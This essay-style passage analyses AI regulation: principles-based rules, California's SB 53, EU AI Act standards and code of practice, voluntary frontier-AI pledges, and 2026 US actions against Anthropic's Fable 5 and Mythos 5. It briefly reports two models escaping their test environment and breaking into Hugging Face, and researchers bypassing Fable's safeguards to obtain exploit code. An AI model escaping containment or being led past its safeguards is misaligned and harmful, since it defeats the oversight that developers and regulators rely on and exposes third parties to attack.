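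That case was easy because few people would have defended the trades. Black found that in ordinary business, firms often cannot tell what the regulator will accept. Some respond cautiously and copy one another, partly because the same consultants advise them, so they make little use of the freedom a principle is supposed to give them. Firms also fear that a regulator will reinterpret a principle after the fact. When an earlier British regulator made firms review years of pension sales, they complained that it had never objected at the time.

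Officials also develop their own interpretations, which outsiders may not know. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify how many of its shares a company had to offer to the public, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%. The market's small community of advisers knew this, but Black warns that in a larger system, different groups can settle on different meanings for the same words. This is especially likely with an international principle, because authorities in 28 jurisdictions would interpret it separately, much as national authorities filled in the FSB's stablecoin recommendations in different ways.

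Regulators then try to clear up the uncertainty by publishing more guidance. The FSA expanded its principle that firms must treat customers fairly into six goals and added case studies, policy papers and many speeches, which compliance staff searched for hints. Its rulebook still ran to several thousand pages. Strict enforcement speeds this up, because a firm that risks a fine for every misjudgement will ask for exact instructions.

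The Basel Committee has accumulated guidance too. Its core principles for bank supervision ran to 28,655 words, compared with 24,656 for the liquidity coverage ratio, according to a Bank of England staff blog post (Brookes, Everitt and Vo, 2022). In November 2025 the Committee decided to consult on consolidating its guidelines and sound practices, which it expected would streamline them significantly. A year later it had finished the consolidated version and was consulting on technical revisions to it, according to a Bank of Japan notice (2026).

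Past some point, adding detail makes a rule less certain because it creates gaps and contradictions. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, noted that the financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles, but that detailed rules did not do much better. Black had earlier advised combining the two, with principles to cover what the drafters missed and detailed rules where firms need certainty. This combination works only if regulators and firms already trust each other a good deal, which would be hard to achieve among rival AI companies and governments.

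### Frequent revision or abstract wording for AI

Suppose a law requires AI developers to use "state-of-the-art" protection against the theft of their models. Legislators would not have to update that wording, because the duty grows stricter as protection improves. But to judge whether its own protection is good enough, a developer has to compare it with that of its competitors, who keep theirs secret. If the whole industry is careless, developers may have to do very little to comply. A law that listed the required protections would tell developers clearly what they must do, but attackers with better AI could soon make the list obsolete.

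Insurers face a version of this problem when they price AI risk. They normally offer limited cover for a new risk and expand it as they collect data on losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that this will not work for AI agents because statistical models of past losses will always lag behind. By their figure, the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a claim from three years ago would involve an agent that could only complete tasks about 1/500 as long as today's agents can.

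Trout and colleagues propose separating the lasting parts from the parts that change. Insurance contracts would use durable definitions, while insurers would set prices partly from current tests of how well an agent performs. Specialist bodies would write and update prescriptive standards for agents. The model is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in this market, but the division of labour does not depend on insurance. This division is close to Black's combination of principles and rules, and the EU is trying something similar with its code of practice.

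Insurers can revise their terms when a policy comes up for renewal, without needing 28 governments to agree. But a developer can decline to buy insurance unless a law or a customer requires it. Trout and colleagues also think the largest risks, such as losing control of an AI system, would need special institutions and government support.

An international network could divide the work in the same way, by agreeing on a principle and letting a smaller technical body maintain the tests. The principle might then last for a decade while the tests changed every few months. But most of the important decisions would move to the technical body. A government that accepts a duty to prevent "unacceptable" risks may object strongly to the test that defines them, so members would probably argue over who controls the body instead of over the wording of the principle.

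### California's middle way

California lets developers write the detailed rules themselves. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that danger, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But it does not specify which tests a company must run or how safe a model must be.

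A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer that invents a better test can therefore adopt it right away, without waiting for legislators to act. The law uses fixed rules where they stay usable, as with reporting deadlines. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

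The obvious objection is that companies decide how strict their own rules are. Black raised it about all regulation that relies on firms' internal systems, which firms design mainly to make a profit. Black points out that if firms and regulators always had the same aims, nobody would need to regulate the firms. Haldane and Madouros made a similar complaint about Basel II, under which banks' own models determined much of their capital requirement. But the Basel Committee wrote the formulas that turned a bank's estimates into capital requirements, and national supervisors had to approve the bank's models. By contrast, SB 53 gives Californian officials no power to reject a weak framework if it covers the required subjects.

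The law may even discourage strong promises. A developer that commits to outside testing before every release breaks the law if it skips a test, while one that promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" runs much less risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, so it probably won't deter a large developer that is in a hurry. Publication is a stronger deterrent because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the frameworks, and a developer that weakens its own has to explain why in public.

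Regulators could also use the published frameworks as drafts for a minimum standard. If most leading developers already run a certain test, requiring all of them to run it would cost little and could pass quickly. The Basel Committee's output floor limited banks' use of their own models in a comparable way, but by then banks had relied on those models for years, and members argued for a long time about where to set the floor. A minimum standard for AI safety would be easier to agree on before developers have built their businesses around weaker promises.

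## Two routes to detailed rules under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad legal duties and leaves others to write the technical detail later, by two routes. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, companies were to follow harmonised standards written by Europe's standards bodies. For general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, independent experts drafted a code of practice. The code took about nine months, while the first harmonised standard took more than three years. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties because so many standards were missing.

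### From a request to the Official Journal

The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, for example, but does not define what level of accuracy is appropriate. A harmonised standard turns such a duty into specifications that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

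CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission had proposed the Act two months earlier. In May 2023 it formally requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Working groups of experts write each draft and try to reach consensus on it. The draft then goes to a public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), a trade-union publication, explains that people from any member country can comment at this stage, even if they don't belong to its national standards body. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote, in which larger countries have more weight. The Commission then checks the standard against the law before publishing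 a reference to it.

Unlike a member of the Basel Committee, a single country therefore cannot block a standard at the final stage. Most of the delay came earlier, in the working groups.

### How far the standards slipped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
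| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | Its reference appears in the Official Journal |

The first standard took 41 months to reach the Official Journal after it was requested, though the plan was to deliver all the standards in 23 months. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists the rest as still in development.

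EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a company organises its procedures, staff and records so that its products comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite and not specific to any industry. A company that follows EN 18286 can show that it has a proper process for testing a recruitment program, but there is still no harmonised standard for how accurate the program must be.

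The drafters started before they knew what the law would require. The Commission sent its request more than a year before legislators finished the Act, then had to update the request. Smith adds in a newsletter on the delays that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no state of the art to write down. The international standards body ISO had published AI standards that JTC 21 could adopt, but these did not cover everything in the Act.

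The Act also extends a method designed for product safety to fundamental rights. Engineers can test whether a toy contains too much lead, but they have no comparable test for whether a hiring program disadvantages older applicants too much, because the answer depends partly on values. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) points out that standards bodies usually address ethics and fundamental rights only in technical reports that impose no requirements.

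A presentation in a Council of the EU document also attributes the delay to the time needed to build consensus and the large number of experts who joined having never drafted a standard. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Its size probably slowed the work, though the novelty of the subject would have slowed a small committee too.

### The emergency measures of 2025

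In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC said that work would extend into 2026 and that they were taking "extraordinary measures" to shorten it (Euronews, 2025). They went further on 30 September, when their technical board stopped registering new AI projects unconnected with the Commission's 2023 request until the requested standards had completed their enquiries. Companies that wanted a standard on something the request had not foreseen would have to wait. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) notes that the board accepted that some of the blocked proposals met a real market need.

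Two weeks later the boards changed the procedure itself. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the main steps. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could make final comments on these drafts before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would save the comments for the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

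The law firm CMS reported that several members of the committee had objected to the measures, warning of weaker consensus and serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. However, an open enquiry does little for a commenter who finds a mistake in a draft if the mistake stays in the published standard until its next version. A flawed standard may still be better than none for companies that have to comply in the meantime.

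The measures have not kept the standards on schedule. In January 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027. The Commission took three months to publish the reference to EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long with the late standards, companies will have about five months to apply them before the first high-risk duties begin, even though those duties have already been postponed by 16 months.

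### The Digital Omnibus

Businesses used the missing standards to argue for more time. More than 110 companies based in the EU lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission refused a pause in July 2025, but in November it proposed a postponement in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would have started a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than a final deadline. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead.

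| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Spanish law firm Garrigues reported that the governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026 and that the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) list late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons for the change. The Commission had missed its February deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March, seven months after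 the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. The original date might therefore have slipped even if the standards had been on time.

The postponement also permanently exempts some systems. A high-risk system on the EU market before the duties begin is exempt from most of them unless its maker significantly changes the design. If a company sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030, but private ones have no deadline. AI companies revise their products often, so many products will lose the exemption, though how many depends on which changes regulators treat as significant.

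Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only delayed this underlying problem. If that is right, finished standards will not make the duties workable. The Omnibus also gave the standards bodies more work, because the Commission must now ask them for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together.

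Postponement also creates a bad incentive. Lewis and colleagues observe that most people who help write standards come from large multinational companies, because small firms and charities can rarely spare an expert for years. Some of these multinationals will have to obey the rules, and if late standards lead to later duties, they lose little by arguing over a draft for another six months. A procedure meant to be fast shouldn't reward delay, though there is no public evidence that any company stalled on purpose.

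### The fallback the Commission did not use

*Article 41* of the Act lets the European Commission write common specifications, which give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission can do this only if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights, or delivered something that did not fit the request. There must also be no published reference to a suitable standard and none expected within a reasonable period.

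The Commission consults an advisory forum, then puts its draft to a committee of national representatives. Companies that do not follow the specifications must justify an alternative that is at least as good. When a harmonised standard on the same subject appears in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the specifications that the standard replaces.

By September 2025 the standards bodies had missed both deadlines, so the Commission could have argued that it met the conditions. It chose not to, and *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that officials told lawmakers they had neither the time nor the resources. Three months later, CADE reported that the Commission was planning non-binding guidelines as a stopgap.

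The officials' explanation is plausible, since writing specifications for ten technical areas takes much the same expertise as writing standards, and many of the experts were already busy in JTC 21. But it also means the fallback put little pressure on the standards bodies. To create that pressure, the Commission would have had to start its own drafts well before the deadline, which would have meant doing some of the work twice.

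### How thirteen experts wrote the code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting of the code of practice. It invited participants in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. About 1,000 people took part, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. The first plenary met on 30 September 2024. Drafts followed in November, December and March, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025.

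The code arrived ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, overrunning its schedule by about a third, but still three weeks before the duties on new models began. The Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate.

Of the code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly. The longest, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on how much computing power the developer used in training. Developers of these models must assess at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They must also report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two to 15 days.

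The experts let each developer decide what level of risk it will accept, but the developer has to justify the decision to the AI Office. This avoided the question of where to set the limit, which had held up the Basel Committee's output floor. During the drafting, in March 2025, the experts moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every developer had to assess to a list of others to consider, and campaigners protested.

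Participants could comment on the drafts but had no vote. If companies and charities disagreed about a sentence, the chairs could choose a wording and move on, whereas a JTC 21 working group would normally have kept negotiating. This procedural advantage is close to the neutral tie-breaker that Farrell and Simcoe recommend, and it did not require excluding anyone. But access was unequal because model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

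The first full list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, had about 25 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list either.

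Companies that refuse to sign the code of practice, such as Meta, still have to meet the same legal duties and show the AI Office how they do so. Signing mainly gives a developer a known way to demonstrate compliance and helps the regulator know what to check.

### Since enforcement began

The duties on new models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

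The AI Office acted soon after its enforcement powers began, sending its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. But Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began. The Omnibus makes the office responsible for more AI systems and requires the Commission to give it enough people and money.

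An incident tested the reporting rules just before the enforcement powers took effect. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI had signed the code, but the Commission could not yet fine developers for breaking the underlying duties.

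Guidance on the code has begun to appear, as it did for the British principles that Black studied. Commitment 8 requires developers to decide who inside the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist for one of the commitment's three measures. Some questions of interpretation that a longer drafting process might have settled are therefore being addressed when the code is already in use.

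### Comparing the two routes

| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a usable text | 41 months for the first, others unfinished | 9 months |
| Who settled the wording | Experts by consensus, normally followed by a national vote | 13 independent experts, after comments |
| Who follows it | Makers of high-risk systems in many industries | Developers of general-purpose models |
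| Detail | Technical specifications | Mostly procedures, with limits left to developers |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Revision | New draft, enquiry and Official Journal reference | New draft, Commission assessment and signatures |

The differences in subject matter are a good reason for caution about concluding that the EU should have used a code for everything. The 13 experts dealt with one kind of product and a small number of leading developers, several of which already published safety policies. Rules for high-risk systems must suit products as different as hospital scanners, credit scores and exam-marking programs, whose makers range from multinationals to firms with ten employees. Experts on large language models could not have settled the rules for all these products in nine months.

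A later code shows that having many signatories does not have to slow the work. The Commission started work on a code about labelling AI-generated content in November 2025. By the end of July 2026 more than 180 organisations had signed it, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But its subject was much narrower than high-risk AI, so it supports using codes for single questions more than for the whole field.

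The law also gave developers a reason to agree on the code. They knew that the duties would begin on 2 August 2025 whether or not the code was ready. If the experts failed to produce it, the Commission could impose common rules of its own. A developer that blocked agreement would have faced the same duties with less guidance and perhaps stricter rules.

The standards were late even though the same law backed them with deadlines and a fallback. Legal backing speeds up drafting only if companies expect the duties to start on time. Developers of general-purpose models had reason to expect that in 2025. Makers of high-risk systems had more reason to expect a postponement, and they got one. Who could settle the wording also matters, because the chairs of the code of practice could meet a deadline without waiting for everyone to agree.

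The code's advantage is smaller when measured over the full implementation lag. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made general-purpose models an urgent issue, and enforcement began 44 months later. Experts spent nine of those months drafting the code. Faster drafting would not have brought enforcement forward, because the Act had already fixed the dates. For the listed high-risk uses, the lag from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 will be 79 months if the December 2027 date holds.

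### Legal weight, openness and revision

The code took less time partly because it has less legal force. The original Act let the Commission use a formal legal act to give a code general validity throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. This makes a revised code quicker to bring into use, but a developer that follows it has less protection if the AI Office later disagrees about what the law requires.

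The need for signatures may be a bigger obstacle to revising the code of practice. Experts can write a stricter version in months, but developers do not have to sign it. A developer that dislikes a new testing requirement could leave and argue that its own methods satisfy the Act. The AI Office would then have to examine those methods separately, with its small staff. A revised standard avoids this problem because it needs no signatures, but its drafters have to repeat most of the slow procedure.

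The code is free to read, whereas standards bodies normally sell their texts to fund their work. Lewis and colleagues describe a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, which leaves that funding in doubt. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The slower route has therefore drawn complaints about its legitimacy even though it relies on consensus among experts.

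Under the Act, developers can rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models replaces it. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard. Without that request, it also could not use Article 41 to set common specifications for these models. The code, which experts wrote in nine months as an interim measure, may therefore have to serve for years, and its signatories are free to refuse revisions.

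## AI pledges, codes and orders made in months, and how long they lasted

Thirteen experts took nine months to write the EU's code of practice. Governments and companies had already produced six well-known measures on frontier AI between July 2023 and November 2024, each within about six months of its public start. Only one of the six, an executive order, put a legal duty on developers, and President Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months after Joe Biden signed it.

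| Instrument | Agreed | Months from start | What it asked for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments | July 2023 | 2.5 | Safety tests, protection of models against theft, watermarks, public reports | Never withdrawn, but no official monitoring |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | 5 | 11 broad actions on testing, security and disclosure | Continued through an OECD reporting scheme |
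| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 3 | Reports to the government on the largest training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 5 | Recognition of the risks and cooperation in studying them | Largely faded, apart from its scientific report |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 6 | Published company safety frameworks | Partly absorbed into EU and Californian rules |
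| International network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | 6 | Joint research and testing | Renamed, with a narrower purpose |

Each count of months starts from the first public step. For the White House commitments, this was a meeting with the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023. For the Seoul commitments, it was the announcement at Bletchley that South Korea would co-host the next summit. Officials may have started work earlier.

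### Why these texts took only months

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, so officials did not have to satisfy a whole industry. The Bletchley Declaration had the support of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU. The Basel Committee also has members from 28 jurisdictions, so small numbers cannot explain why the declaration took only five months. Its signatories could agree that quickly because it required almost nothing that might hurt their own companies.

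The texts were worded generally, and only the executive order had legal force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the White House set out its eight commitments in a three-page document. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company has little reason to argue over the meaning of such a promise if it faces no fine for breaking it.

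Companies could also agree quickly because some of them already did what they were pledging. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledges made there mostly called for other developers to do the same. Summit dates sped up agreement too, as they had with Basel III in 2010, because the host government needed something to announce.

Executive Order 14110 was quick because it did not need a vote in Congress. A president can sign an order alone, and officials based the order's reporting duty on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950.

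### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

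The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Companies did best where they had commercial reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a formal arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested their models for every type of risk listed in the commitments. The average score for protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

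The low security score is partly a product of the method, because companies may keep good defences secret and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Still, for each of the three security indicators, Wang and colleagues found at least one company that met it publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The high scores also call for caution. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but some earned full marks because they made no audio or images to watermark. The eight companies that did make audio or images averaged 84%.

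The study has no measurements from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the leading companies agreed quickly partly because the commitments required little that was new.

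The general wording also made compliance hard to judge, and the two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations. On protecting children, for example, the team gave Meta a point for working with child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The White House had saved time by leaving the terms undefined, so the researchers had to define them two years later, and their definitions were not binding.

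### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul commitments were more specific. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), 20 companies eventually promised to assess the risks of their models, decide what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each was supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

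By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Unlike under the White House commitments, anyone could see who had missed the deadline, but there was no penalty for missing it.

The frameworks that did appear were mostly weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

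That 54% is the more useful number for a regulator. It reflects what at least one competitor has already promised on each point, so a rule requiring it would demand nothing untried. But it covers only written promises, and Stelling and colleagues complain that many were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outside reviewers check whether companies follow their frameworks. It reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews; most signatories had not.

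### Which instruments survived

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers to report training runs above a threshold that Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when the order was revoked. The order had taken three months to produce, but turning it into a lasting rule would have taken longer than the Biden administration had left.

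The White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration lost influence, though no one repealed them. The companies had said they intended to honour their commitments until regulations covered the same issues, and by the summer of 2026 Congress had passed no such law. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, which gave safety less prominence than Bletchley had. The declaration's most durable result is the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, which appeared again in February 2026 as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

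The Hiroshima code lasted better because the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, set up a scheme for companies to report how they apply it. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The G7 took five months to agree the code and another 15 to start the reporting. The OECD does not audit the answers, so readers can compare only what companies say about their practices.

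The safety institutes changed their names and priorities. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on competitiveness and foreign models. In December 2025 the international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

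Much of the institutes' practical work continued. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let the American institute test major new models before and after release, and it was still testing Anthropic's in June 2026. A new government with different priorities can still use an institute's staff, equipment and access to models, but it has less use for a declaration its predecessor signed.

Lawmakers adopted the Seoul summit's main idea, company safety frameworks. Both the EU code of practice and California's SB 53 rely on them, and SB 53 took effect 19 months after the summit. Companies had already shown during the voluntary stage that they could write these frameworks, which probably made it easier to require them.

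### The American order of June 2026

The Trump administration was writing its own AI order 15 months after it revoked Biden's. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which results made a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access, which is most of a doubling time at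 the current pace of AI progress.

The order also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes some overlap with the tasks in Biden's order, but describes a shift in emphasis from whether AI reflects human values to whether it threatens security. It warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if a major developer did not take part.

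Within ten days the government had used a much stronger power.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department applies export controls to both models |
| 26 June | Government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
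| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 31 July | Date on the voluntary framework |
| 30 October | Government refuses to release the framework |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

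The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but led to more refusals of harmless requests, and the government lifted the controls.

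This account comes from a company defending its product, and the government has not published its evidence. If the account is right, the controls removed an ability that attackers could still get elsewhere. The controls did lead to a tighter safeguard within 18 days.

The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but this voluntary testing did not prevent the clash. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a weakness had to be to justify taking a model off the market.

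### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

Critics on both the left and the right say the arrangement amounts to a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from a right-leaning think tank, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion. Its main evidence is that two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI restricted its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 to partners known to the government, then waited 12 days for permission to widen the release.

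OpenAI did this at the government's request. Nobody has shown that officials threatened the company, and they had little need to, because they had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully use the order to create a compulsory permit, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one. The Commerce Department instead used export-control law, which already lets it require a licence before certain technology reaches foreigners. Anthropic's models were subject to that requirement for 18 days. The commerce secretary told Anthropic in the letter ending the controls that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export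 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

An ordinary licensing system would in some ways be easier for applicants. Someone applying for a banking licence can read the conditions, learn why an application failed and usually appeal. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the new approvals to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

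The framework has done little to answer that complaint because it is secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 60 pages of records, including a seven-page framework, and claimed that all were exempt from release. The government may have good reasons to hide its cyber tests, since a developer or an attacker who knew them could prepare for them. The case for hiding which models the framework covers or how long a review may take seems weaker.

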